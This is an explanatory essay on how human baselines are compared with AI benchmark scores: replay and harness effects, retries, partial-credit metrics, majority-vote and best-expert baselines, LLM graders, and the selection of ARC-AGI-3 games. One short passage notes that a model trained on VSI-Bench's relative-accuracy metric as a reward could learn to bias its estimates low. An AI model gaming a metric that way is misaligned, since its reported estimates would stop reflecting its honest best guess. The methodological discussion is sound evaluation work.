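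Letting people replay a clip freely surely helps them compared with a single hearing, but it may also make the conditions more equal for people and models, at least when the model receives the whole clip. A model has the part of the clip it received available while it works out its answer, whereas a person who hears a recording once has to rely on memory. Many systems process only a sample of a video's frames, however, and replay cannot supply the frames they never received.

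We can't say how many points replay added to people's scores without a second group who heard each clip only once. Replay seems very unlikely to explain the 74-point gap on simple questions, but it could explain a good part of the 11-point gap. Wang and colleagues warn that direct comparisons of human and model scores can mislead, and recommend using the benchmark to examine where a model's abilities are uneven.

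One of the models in AVI-Bench had a much larger handicap than any listener. At the time, OpenAI offered no interface that let one model take in both sound and pictures. Wang and colleagues therefore had an audio version of GPT-4o describe each sound in words, then passed the description to the version that handles images. This combination scored 0.4% on simple questions about sounds. The score is very little evidence of what GPT-4o could hear, because a caption such as "a tone plays" leaves out which of two tones was louder.

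The handicap also affected the ranking. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost the same average over the whole benchmark, 40.7% and 40.4%. On a summary score that penalises uneven abilities, GPT-4o scored only 0.6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 23.3. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's near-zero score on sounds, and much of that difference must come from the captions.

Text can also put people at a disadvantage. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced SiT-Bench, a set of 3,892 text-only questions about spatial scenes. They turned photographs, floor plans and simulated scenes into written descriptions, often with distances and angles, to test whether language models can reason about space without seeing it. People scored 74.4% and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%. Guessing would score about 27%.

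The people presumably read the same descriptions as the models. Text is the most natural format for a language model, whereas people usually judge where things are by looking. Someone who reads that a red mixer stands at the left edge of the east view and in the middle of the north view has to work out whether there are one or two mixers, which they could easily see if they were standing in the car park.

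The disadvantage shows in some of the individual tasks. On questions about how a camera or an object had moved, people scored 83% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 93%. The model was better at working out motion from sentences, which is not evidence that it is better at noticing motion. But on questions about the layout of a scene, people scored 80% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 45%, even though the format suited the model. Their lead would probably be larger with pictures, although models that process images might also gain.

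SiT-Bench is therefore a fair test of reasoning from descriptions, which is what Guo and colleagues built it for. Its human score of 74.4% is a poor estimate of human spatial ability, so a future model that scores 80% will not have shown that it understands space better than people do.

### Actions, tools, attempts and time

The effect of access to information and retries is clearest in robotics. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the AVI-Bench team) tested AI agents that control simulated robots, either directly or by writing programs. In the Standard setting, the agent has only the robot's sensors and normally cannot start again. In the Privileged setting, it can read the exact state of the simulation and reset without limit, so it can search for a solution by trial and error. Both settings use the same tasks, starting scenes, time limits and rules for success.

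The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the company's Codex software, solved 77% of 391 hard tasks in the Privileged setting and 30% of the same tasks in the Standard setting. To find out why, Wang and colleagues restored two of the missing advantages separately and together:

| What GPT-6 Astra could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Robot's sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
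| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and resets | 68% |
| Full Privileged setting | 77% |

The first row comes from a separate run, so it differs slightly from 30%. Resets helped more than knowing exactly where everything was. In the run with resets alone, 66% of the successes came in episodes that started from a saved state, so the agent was usually repeating a difficult step without redoing the whole task.

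The main results include no human baseline, but the model's standing against one would depend on the setting. If people operated the same robots through their cameras and solved 55% of the tasks, the model would be 25 points behind them in the Standard setting and 22 points ahead in the Privileged setting. A person at the controls has neither the simulator's coordinates nor the ability to rewind, so the Standard setting is the right comparison for a claim about real robots. Wang and colleagues present the Privileged setting as an approximate upper bound and as a way to generate training data, and both are good reasons to run it. It would be misleading only if someone compared the model's 77% with a human score from the Standard setting.

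Tools can matter as much as information. In one task, the agent controls two humanoid robots in a soccer match and has to make them walk joint by joint. Wang and colleagues prepared one version with a graphics processor, a training library and an example of how to train, and another with none of these. In the Standard setting, agents won three of 12 matches with these tools, each time using a controller they had trained, and none of 12 without them. The two versions differ in several ways, so we can't say which tool made the difference. Still, the result without the tools is weak evidence that the agent cannot play soccer.

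The same applies to the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the full set of 456 Standard tasks in Codex and 22% in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. The harness has also affected scores on ARC-AGI-3. Two other models' scores changed much less between Codex and Claude Code, so no single correction would work for all models. A score therefore measures a model in a particular harness, just as the MMMU students' score measures students with textbooks.

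Extra attempts can produce an apparent match with people out of nothing. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each try and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An agent that succeeds a third of the time scores 70% if researchers count any success in three tries. It would then appear equal to a person who succeeds 70% of the time on a single try.

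An agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so real attempts are not independent. When Wang and colleagues reran the Standard tasks without resets or extra information, GPT-6 Astra solved only 14–19% of the tasks it had failed before, depending on the kind of step where it had failed. The agent also got no signal when it had succeeded in this run, which may have lowered its score slightly. The formula therefore exaggerates the benefit of retries, but the benefit is still large enough to distort a comparison. If the agent gets three tries, people should also get three, or both should be judged on the first.

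Time is hard to match because people and models use it differently. The Standard setting pauses the simulation while the agent thinks, but a human operator of a real robot gets no such pause. On 54 tasks run both ways, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 with the pause and 17 without it. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, solved 15 with the pause and 5 without it.

In SIMA 2, the SIMA Team gave human players the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds. Players often ran out of time because they were not yet paying attention, the connection lagged or they could not operate the menus fast enough. The team therefore also measured people without the limits and treats that score as an approximate upper bound. Removing the limits raised the human score substantially in combat. People tended to fail for lack of time and agents because they explored badly, and the team warns against reading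 too much into a direct comparison.

Thinking time matters for written questions too. On SiT-Bench, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 37% when it answered at once and 44% when it reasoned first, which raised its average time per question from 2.7 seconds to 190. A human baseline for the 44% score should come from people who could take a few minutes per question. People hurrying through a long survey for a flat fee would be a closer match for the 37% score.

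### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, what someone knows or can do, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's work on language. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that research comparing people with machines had neglected this distinction. When a machine fails where people succeed, it may lack the ability, or the test conditions may prevent it from showing the ability. The same is true when people fail. For example, a player who knows where the campfire is may still miss a three-second limit because the connection lags.

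Firestone proposed making comparisons fairer by putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Zhou and Firestone (2019) took the second approach. Image classifiers sometimes assign a familiar label, such as the name of a bird, to a pattern that looks to people like television static. A person can call the pattern "static", but the classifier has no such label to choose. Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which of its labels the machine had given each picture, and the participants chose correctly more often than expected by chance. This suggests that part of the apparent difference between people and classifiers came from the labels available to each. It does not show that people see birds in static, because the participants were asked to guess the machine's answer.

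Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) turned similar concerns into a checklist in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. They advise researchers to isolate the property they want to compare and to align the experimental conditions. They also advise distinguishing a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary, and testing whether a mechanism still works on other kinds of images. The fifth point is to resist human bias, the habit of assuming that a machine must have reached a right answer the way a person would.

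In their own example of aligning conditions, the original experiment had already used the same pictures for people and models. Ullman and colleagues had cut down photographs until they found the smallest pieces that people could still recognise. When they made these pieces slightly smaller, human recognition fell sharply, while the recognition scores of computer models fell only a little. This looked like a basic difference between human and machine vision.

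However, the pieces were chosen at the limit of what people can recognise, and a model's limit may lie elsewhere. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a model instead of people, to find the model's own smallest recognisable pieces. The model's recognition then fell sharply too. The earlier difference arose because the model was tested on pieces selected for people, and it disappeared when the same search procedure was used for both.

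### When to match and when to adapt

The experiment with the cut-down photographs is a good argument against assuming that identical conditions are fair. A format usually suits one side better, often because researchers designed it with that side in mind. If Guo and colleagues had shown people the original photographs and given the language models the descriptions, the formats would have differed, but each side would have had one it could use. Psychologists face the same problem when they test animals, because an animal that can count may still fail a counting test if it can't use the format.

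But adapting the test conditions is easy to abuse. Anyone who dislikes a result can call it a performance problem and change the conditions until the result changes. A developer might spend weeks improving a model's prompt and harness on the test itself, then compare the best result with people who saw one version of the instructions once. Some supposed obstacles are also part of the ability being tested. If the task is to pick up a cup using only camera images, an agent that needs the coordinates of every object lacks part of that ability.

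One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the change would help a participant who lacked the ability being tested. Exact coordinates help an agent that cannot interpret a camera image, so they give away part of the answer in a test of robot control. Clearer instructions on which button to press do little for someone who can't work out where the campfire is. The short prompt in Lampinen's study is harder to classify, because its examples might teach the model something about nested sentences as well as explain the task. But the people in the earlier study had received far more training of the same kind, so the prompt made that comparison more equal.

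The right conditions also depend on the claim. If a hospital is choosing between people and a model to read its scans, each side should work as it would in practice. The doctors should have their usual screens and the patient's history, and the model its own harness. Their conditions will differ, so the claim is about two complete ways of doing the job. A claim that a model perceives or reasons better than people needs much tighter control. Both sides must receive the same information, though not necessarily in the same form, and the same number of tries. The time limit should affect the results only if speed is part of the claim.

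People and agents are best compared at the same stage of learning. Newcomers are the natural comparison for an agent in an unfamiliar game, and experienced players for an agent that has trained on it. People soon stop being newcomers, so a baseline for unfamiliar tasks needs many people who do a few items each. The five people who each did 20 ALFRED tasks must have become more comfortable with the simulator. That was acceptable for checking whether the instructions made sense, but it would have been a problem if the aim were to measure how people cope with a simulator they have never used.

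If researchers are unsure whether a condition matters, they can vary it on a sample of the items. The SIMA Team did this with time limits, and Wang and colleagues did it with resets and object state. AVI-Bench could have allowed replay to three of its six participants and a single hearing to the rest, although groups that small would have revealed only a large effect. If the gap between people and the model barely changes, researchers can use the cheaper version for the remaining items. If it changes a lot, the paper should report both figures and the conditions that produced each.

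## Scoring people with the metric used for models

The scoring rule can favour people or models even when both do the same task under similar conditions. It determines how much credit a near miss gets, how blank answers are scored and how many people's answers go into one score. VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about rooms shown on video, is a useful example because people score almost perfectly on some of its tasks and below 50% on others.

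*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. (A different team made SSI-Bench.) Four of its eight tasks are multiple choice: which object is nearest to another, in which direction something lies, which turns complete a route, and in what order objects first appear. The other four require a number: how many chairs there are, how long the sofa is, how far the kettle is from the suitcase, and how large the room is.

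For the human baseline, Yang and colleagues had evaluators independently answer 400 questions, 50 from each task. The evaluators had unlimited time and could replay the videos. They averaged 79%, 33 points above the best model at the time.

The table below gives the human scores for each task, as reproduced in *Ouroboros-Spatial* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and the model scores from *SSR* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 is a general-purpose model from 2025, and SSR is a much smaller model that Huawei trained on spatial questions.

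| Task | Most common answer every time | People | GPT-5 | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of appearance | 25.2 | 100.0 | 68.9 | 85.0 |
| Relative direction | 47.9 | 95.8 | 48.6 | 93.4 |
| Route planning | 28.4 | 95.8 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| Relative distance | 25.1 | 94.7 | 63.7 | 71.3 |
| Object counting | 62.1 | 94.3 | 53.5 | 70.5 |
| Object size | 29.9 | 60.4 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| Absolute distance | 32.0 | 47.0 | 34.4 | 67.1 |
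| Room size | 33.1 | 45.9 | 47.5 | 79.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 79.2 | 55.0 | 73.9 |

Both papers label the first column "random", which must be a mistake. The column shows what someone would score by giving each task's most common answer every time without watching the video. Guessing numbers at random has no fixed score, and *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of the benchmark, reports that a model gets the column's 62% on counting by always answering "2". On room size, people who watched the video scored only 13 points higher than the column's figure.

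### Partial credit for estimates

Nobody can state the length of a sofa exactly from a video, so marking numbers as simply right or wrong would give almost everyone zero. Yang and colleagues instead use mean relative accuracy, which gives partial credit. It compares the relative error of an answer with ten thresholds, from 50% down to 5%, and the score is the share of thresholds that the error stays under:

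$$\text{MRA}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t\in\{0.05,\,0.10,\,\dots,\,0.50\}}\mathbb{1}\left(\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y}<t\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the answer given, $y$ is the true value and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two objects are 2.00 metres apart and someone guesses 2.46 metres. The error is 23%, which is below the six thresholds from 50% to 25% but above the four from 20% to 5%, so the guess scores 0.6.

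The human score on absolute distance is 47.0%, about what a person would get if every guess were off by 25–35%. An error that size seems quite good for judging by eye. A perfect score requires an error below 5%, so a guess for a room of 20 square metres has to fall between 19 and 21.

The same rough knowledge earns a much higher score on multiple-choice questions than on questions that ask for a number. People scored 94.7% at picking the nearest of several objects but 47.0% at stating a distance in metres, though both tasks draw on a sense of how far apart things are. The average of 79.2% combines these scores as if a point meant the same thing on both tasks.

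The metric also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. A guess of two thirds of the true length is 33% off and scores 0.4, while a guess of one and a half times the true length is 50% off and scores 0. When the length is uncertain, guessing slightly low therefore gives a better expected score. A model trained with this metric as its reward could learn to do that, while a person giving an honest best guess would not adjust it downward.

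Counting questions use the same metric, which gives odd results for small numbers. If a room has three chairs, the answer "2" earns 0.4, but if it has two, the answer "3" earns nothing. A model that always answers "2" scores 62% on the counting questions. It gets 53 points from the 53% of questions where 2 is correct, and the other nine from partial credit where the correct count is 3.

### Why trained models beat people at measuring

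SSR scores higher than people on all three measurement tasks. GPT-5, which lacks SSR's specialised training, scores 13 points higher than people on object size and about the same on room size. Zhang and colleagues say SSR leads because it has learned the numbers from a large dataset, while people rely on rough, qualitative rules and struggle to give precise measurements from visual memory.

This is probably right, but it also means that SSR and the human evaluators had very different preparation. SSR trained on about 5.6 million examples and then on another 917,000, some of them made from other rooms in the collections that supplied VSI-Bench's videos. The evaluators had seen rooms all their lives, but few people regularly estimate a floor area and then learn the correct figure. A carpenter or an estate agent might do much better, and so might anyone after practising on twenty rooms with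 feedback. As far as the published accounts show, nobody has tested this.

Errors in the answer key can also lower people's scores. VSI-Bench calculates each room's area with an algorithm that draws an outline around a 3D scan, and the scans are noisy. *ReVSI* checked every question in three of the tasks by hand and found frequent errors in the room sizes, especially for open areas such as libraries, as well as doors and windows with implausible heights. A person who correctly judges the size of a mismeasured room loses points. A model trained on answers from similar scans can learn to reproduce the errors, much as image classifiers learned ImageNet's labelling habits.

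The results on *ReVSI*, which has new annotations and new questions, fit this explanation. The commercial models did at least as well on it as on VSI-Bench, while training on spatial data helped models much less than it had on VSI-Bench. But *ReVSI* also has fewer predictable answers, so we can't attribute these differences entirely to the corrected measurements.

Some of people's lead on the other tasks has a similar cause, which puts the models at a disadvantage. The answer key assumes that the test-taker has seen the whole video, as people had. Many models get only 32 frames, as SSR did, and an object in the question may not appear in any of them. *ReVSI* identifies order of appearance, on which people scored 100%, as the task that suffers most, and it remains unreliable even with 64 frames.

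SSR is 5 points behind people overall, but the gap differs sharply by type of task. SSR is ahead by an average of 23 points on the three measurement tasks and behind by an average of 22 on the other five. If VSI-Bench had five measurement tasks and three of the others, the same average gaps would put SSR about 6 points ahead of people overall.

The choice of metric had a larger effect in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared GPT-5 with people on only the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench and rescaled the scores so that guessing earns 0. People scored 95 and GPT-5 scored 36, a gap of 59 points. On VSI-Bench's own average, the gap is 24 points. Leaving out the numerical tasks widens it to about 39, and the rest of the increase comes from the rescaling and a different prompt. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader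 who saw only the 59-point gap would think GPT-5 was much further behind people than a reader who saw only the 24-point gap.

### What the debiased version revealed

People and models can also reach the same score in different ways. Someone can guess a fridge's height without seeing it, because most fridges are about the same height. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how well a model could score on VSI-Bench using such shortcuts. Without showing it any videos, they trained a language model on the text of four fifths of the questions, with the answers, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until the model had answered every question.

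Training raised this blind model's score from 24.7% to 42.7%, and its score on numerical questions from 24.0% to 46.0%. Because the model had access to answers from the test, its score measures the benchmark's weaknesses and is weak evidence of what an ordinary model would do.

In a more realistic test, Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but were about other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so most of the improvement probably came from learning what the answers tend to be.

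Brown and colleagues then removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to predict without looking. Their filters dropped, for example, questions about objects close to the average size for their category. The trained model's scores changed as follows:

| | All 5,130 questions | Debiased version, 2,362 questions |
|---|---|---|
| With video | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Without video | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Difference | 12.4 | 16.7 |

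Removing the same share of questions at random left the difference at 12.4, so the filters did more than shrink the test. The model still scored 32% without the video, so some shortcuts remained. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the debiased version as a separate test rather than a replacement.

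Whether using typical sizes counts as cheating depends on what the score is meant to show. A robot checking whether a fridge will fit through a door benefits from knowing how big fridges usually are, and people often use such knowledge. But a high score that rests on this knowledge is weak evidence that a model can measure what it sees. The filters may even lower people's scores, because an unusually small fridge can fool people too.

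Zhang and colleagues list no human score for the debiased version, and people's 79.2% on the original is no substitute. Yang's team could easily get a rough figure by rescoring the answers they already have, using only the questions that remain after filtering. If the 400 questions in the human test are typical, about 184 of them remain. With about 23 questions per task, the result would be imprecise, but it would show whether people's scores fall as much as the models' do.

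SSR scores 69.9% on the debiased version, 4 points below its original score. Cambrian-S, an earlier spatial model, falls 11 points, from 67.5% to 56.3%. SSR seems to depend less on predictable answers than Cambrian-S does, although the changed mix of questions makes the size of each fall hard to interpret.

On the original test, SSR's 73.9% is at or near the top of the 2026 results for models that work from the video. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0% and *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 72.3%, and all three scores are below the human average. The *SpatialSpeak* model scored 63.3% with its normal training data and reached 73.0% only after its developers added three more spatial datasets, so some of the recent progress comes from more training on this kind of question.

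*RieMind* (2026) reports 89.5% on a subset of VSI-Bench for GPT-4.1 with software tools that compute the geometry of the scene. The paper describes this as close to an upper bound because it tests only how well the model reasons with the tools. The human evaluators who scored 79.2% had to judge distances by eye, so the two scores don't measure the same ability.

General-purpose models are further behind people on VSI-Bench. Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.5% or 56.0% there, depending on the source, while *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) lists it at 60.9% on ReVSI. VSI-Bench may therefore understate the ability of general-purpose models, in addition to overstating that of models trained on similar data.

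### The average person, the majority and the best person

A human baseline also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. Suppose that three people answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 80% of the time. The average person scores 80%. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3+3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2=0.512+0.384=0.896$$

The majority-vote score is 89.6%. Counting an item as correct when at least one of the three people gets it right raises the score to 99.2%. A model that scores 85% would score above the average person but below the majority vote, even though the people and their answers are the same in both comparisons.

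Majority voting helps only when people are right more often than they are wrong. If each of three people is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. This calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, which they rarely do.

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested both baselines on a social judgment. Participants decided from a 20-second excerpt of a conversation whether two people playing an icebreaker game already knew each other. Half of the 96 pairs did. Separate groups of about 90 people read the transcript, heard the audio or watched the video with sound. Each person judged 32 pairs, and each pair got 25–35 judgments.

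| | Average person | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Audio | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

With video, the best model scored 6 points above the average person and 5 points below the majority vote. Girard and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between the best model and the majority vote in any of the three formats. Voting made almost no difference with text, because people were only guessing and combining guesses adds no information.

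The video result also shows that people's mistakes were far from independent. If 31 people each had an independent 60.9% chance of being right about every pair, their majority would be right about 89% of the time, but the actual figure was 71.9%. Some pairs fooled most people, and adding more people would only make the majority more likely to be wrong about those pairs. A majority vote also hides how much people disagreed about each pair.

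The best individual scores are less impressive than they look. Some people got close to 75% even with text, where the average was no better than chance. But if 94 people each guessed at random on 32 pairs, the top scorer would be expected to get about 72% right. A best-person baseline needs many items per person, or a second set of items to test whether the top scorer was just lucky.

Picking the best model creates the same problem. Nine models took the text version. If all nine had answered by coin flip, the best would be expected to score about 58% on the 96 pairs, so the top model's 56.2% is no evidence that it can do the task.

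Accuracy also hid a difference in how people and models answered. With video, the best model recognised 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the pairs who knew each other, because it said "stranger" too often. The human majority got 75% and 70%. Girard and colleagues separated ability from this tendency with a measure called $d'$ (d-prime). If $H$ is the share of familiar pairs that a rater calls familiar, $F$ is the share of strangers that the rater calls familiar, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

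$$d'=z(H)-z(F).$$

The model scored 1.12 and the majority 1.16, so they were about equally good at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The majority's higher accuracy depended on the even mix of pairs. If 80% of the pairs had been strangers, and the model and the majority had responded to each kind of pair as before, the model would have scored about 82% and the majority about 74%. Changing the mix can therefore move a model from behind people to ahead of them, even if it tells the pairs apart no better than before.

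*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the best attempt as its human baseline. It tests how well a participant, human or model, designs experiments in AI research. The participant proposes each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate coding agent carries it out. The eight tasks include selecting training data and training language models. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

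The 24 human participants had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, after Jaffe and Sherburn had paid them to study the relevant field for 4–16 hours. The best attempt on each task became the baseline. The main metric is how much less computing time a model needs to match it. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. (ARC-AGI-3 also scores models on efficiency relative to people.)

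Anthropic's Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), beating the human baseline at roughly a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The comparison favors the humans, because their score is the best of a few attempts while each model's score is an average over six runs per task. The baseline could also be stronger than any one participant, since the person who did best at selecting data may not be the one who did best at training models.

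Luck inflates a best-attempt baseline, as it did for the best MMMU students, and the effect grows with the number of attempts. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Jaffe and Sherburn could have made their baseline considerably harder to beat by hiring ten equally skilled experts per task. A "best expert" score is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how many experts attempted the task.

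A pooled score can also combine the strengths of several people without any voting. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) presents VisReason, a visual reasoning benchmark. Ten graduate students each answered questions in the areas they were best at, and the paper reports their combined accuracy. That score describes a team that divides questions according to its members' strengths. A student who had to answer every question would presumably score lower.

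The right baseline depends on what the model would replace or be compared with. If a single worker does the job now, the natural baseline is the average worker. If a panel decides by vote, as doctors sometimes do on difficult scans, the majority vote is a better baseline. To claim that no human can match a model, evaluators need to compare it with the best person available, with enough attempts to rule out luck.

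Researchers can often report the average, majority and best human scores from the same data. For *StateSight* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, thirty adults answered the same 60 questions, so anyone with their individual answers could calculate all three. This is harder with FriendBench, because each person saw only a third of the pairs and the best scorer may have had easier ones.

### Grading the answers automatically

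Software usually marks the answers, and it can make mistakes that affect only people or only models. In FriendBench, people pressed one of two buttons, while models had to write their answer in a fixed text format, so only a model could give the right answer in the wrong format. Cai and colleagues search each model's reply for an answer in the requested place, then try several other common patterns, and count the reply as wrong if both steps fail. Stricter software would give the same model a lower score without affecting people who answer by clicking.

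Blank answers and refusals need a rule too. Girard and colleagues exclude refusals when they calculate a model's accuracy because they consider declining to answer different from answering wrongly. One of OpenAI's audio models answered only 45% of the questions and got 48.8% of those right, so its score would have been 22% if refusals had counted as errors. *StateSight* instead counts people's blank or invalid answers as wrong, under the same exact-match rules it applies to models.

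Either rule can make sense, as long as it applies to both people and models. The MANBench student who skipped questions would have an unfair advantage over a model that had to answer every question.

Free-text answers are harder to mark because there are many ways to say the same thing. OpenEQA, an embodied benchmark that Majumdar and colleagues introduced in 2024, asks open-ended questions about places that an agent has seen or can explore. A language model compares each answer with a reference answer and grades it from 1 to 5. The benchmark score is the average of

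$$\frac{\text{grade}-1}{4},$$

so a 5 earns full credit, a 3 earns half and a 1 earns nothing.

People and models tend to phrase their answers differently. A person asked where the keys are may type "counter", while a model writes that they are on the kitchen counter next to the toaster. If the person's answer gets a 4 and the model's gets a 5, the person loses 25 points on that question even though both knew where the keys were. If this happened on a fifth of the questions, the human baseline would be 5 points too low.

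The bias could also go the other way. The reference answer may be short because a person wrote it, and a long answer gives the judge more details to disagree with. The judge should take off credit if the model mentions a toaster that isn't there, but it may also wrongly assume the model made up a real toaster because the reference answer doesn't mention it.

Checking that the language model usually agrees with human graders doesn't settle this. The two could rank answers in almost the same order while the language model gave every human answer slightly too little credit. If the judge adds an average error of $e_h$ points to people's scores and $e_m$ points to the model's, then

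$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+e_h-e_m.$$

A judge that marks people and the model down equally leaves the gap between their scores unchanged, but one that takes 5 points from people and none from the model shrinks a 10-point human lead to 5.

To check for this, researchers can mix a few hundred human and model answers, remove any sign of who wrote them and have people grade them using the judge's instructions. They can then compare the judge's average error on the two groups. Graders may recognise a model's style, so researchers can also rewrite all the answers in the same plain form before grading and see whether the gap changes. A simpler precaution is to ask people and models for answers of the same length and give both an example of how much detail to include.

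## Selecting tasks and setting difficulty by human results

Benchmark makers also use human results to decide which items to include. They drop items that people fail, because those may be broken or impossible. Some also drop items that a current model passes, because those seem too easy. Both rules affect the gap between people and models, so readers need to know about them to interpret it.

The best-documented case of selection by human results is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the foundation built and tested them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each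 game has at least six levels, and finishing one unlocks the next. The first level is an easy introduction, but on later levels random play should succeed less than once in 10,000 tries.

When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, it reported two figures that measure different things: humans could solve 100% of the games, and the leading AI models scored below 1%.

### Testing the candidate games

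ARC Prize's designers made 414 candidate games and tested them on members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes weekly 90-minute sessions, for which each participant received about $130 plus $5 for every game they finished. The organisers did not select participants for any skill or tell them that the test involved AI.

Each person got one attempt at a game. They could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. They saw a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended after 30. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The designers revised or dropped games that were too hard. They may also have rejected some games that passed this test, because the games had to differ from one another.

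The single attempt matters because working out the rules is most of the task, and on a second attempt the player already knows them. For the same reason, the foundation did not use results from the thousands of people who can play online. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that some registered players may have tried a game anonymously before logging in, so their first recorded attempt may not have been their first.

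The paper reports 486 participants, the article about the human data reports 458, and a later post from the foundation gives approximately 500. Exclusions may account for the difference, but none of the three sources explains it. The discrepancy makes little difference to the results, because each game's figures come from about ten people whichever total is right.

Two rules probably raised the human results slightly. A session counted as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions, which left out anyone who gave up almost at once. The foundation also excluded a few participants who had apparently misunderstood how the bonus worked and so clicked quickly through many games.

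The payment scheme may have had the opposite effect, because someone stuck on a hard game could earn another $5 sooner by moving on to an easier one. The median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, well short of the prompt at 20 minutes. Some of these people would presumably have finished with more patience or a larger bonus, so the completion rate measures persistence as well as ability.

### What "100% solvable" means

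The 100% figure is about the games. It means that at least two people finished each of them, and it doesn't mean that any one person could finish them all. To see how a typical participant did, we can use the foundation's results for the 25 games that it has made public:

| Game | Attempts | Complete solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
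| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

Most attempts therefore failed. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Leaving out one game, lp85, which accounts for 54 attempts, raises the overall rate only to 45%. The other 110 games are private, and the foundation describes them as significantly harder for both people and AI, so their completion rate is probably lower.

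A person can understand a game without finishing it. Of the 14 people who tried bp35, only two finished all nine levels, but nine completed at least seven.

A completion rate of 42% and a claim of 100% solvability are perfectly compatible. If each of ten people independently finishes a game with probability $p$, the chance that at least two of them finish it is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}-10\,p\,(1-p)^{9}.$$

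With $p=0.42$, the probability is 96%, so nearly every such game would qualify. A game that only one person in ten can finish still has a 26% chance of qualifying. This criterion is lenient, which is reasonable if the aim is to show that ordinary people can do the tasks without training.

The selection also inflates the recorded human results. Among games that one person in ten can finish, only those with at least two finishers qualify. These average 2.3 finishers out of ten, so their recorded completion rate is 23% instead of the true 10%. For games that 42% of people can finish, the same calculation gives an error of only about one percentage point. The bias is concentrated in the hardest games, and testing the selected games again on new people removes it. The same bias affects any benchmark whose makers keep the items that people got right and then report those same answers as the human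 baseline.

### Scoring models by their actions

The other launch figure, below 1%, measures how efficiently models play. If a person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the model needs $a$, the paper's formula for the model's score on that level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A level that the model does not complete scores zero. The formula develops the idea behind path-weighted success, but it compares the model with a person instead of the shortest route, and it squares the ratio. Squaring makes a large difference:

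| Actions the model needs, relative to the person | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| The same number | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| 2 times as many | 25% |
| 5 times as many | 4% |
| 10 times as many | 1% |

Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more, and the game score is the weighted average of the level scores. It cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a model that completes only the first three levels gets at most 6/21, or 29%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

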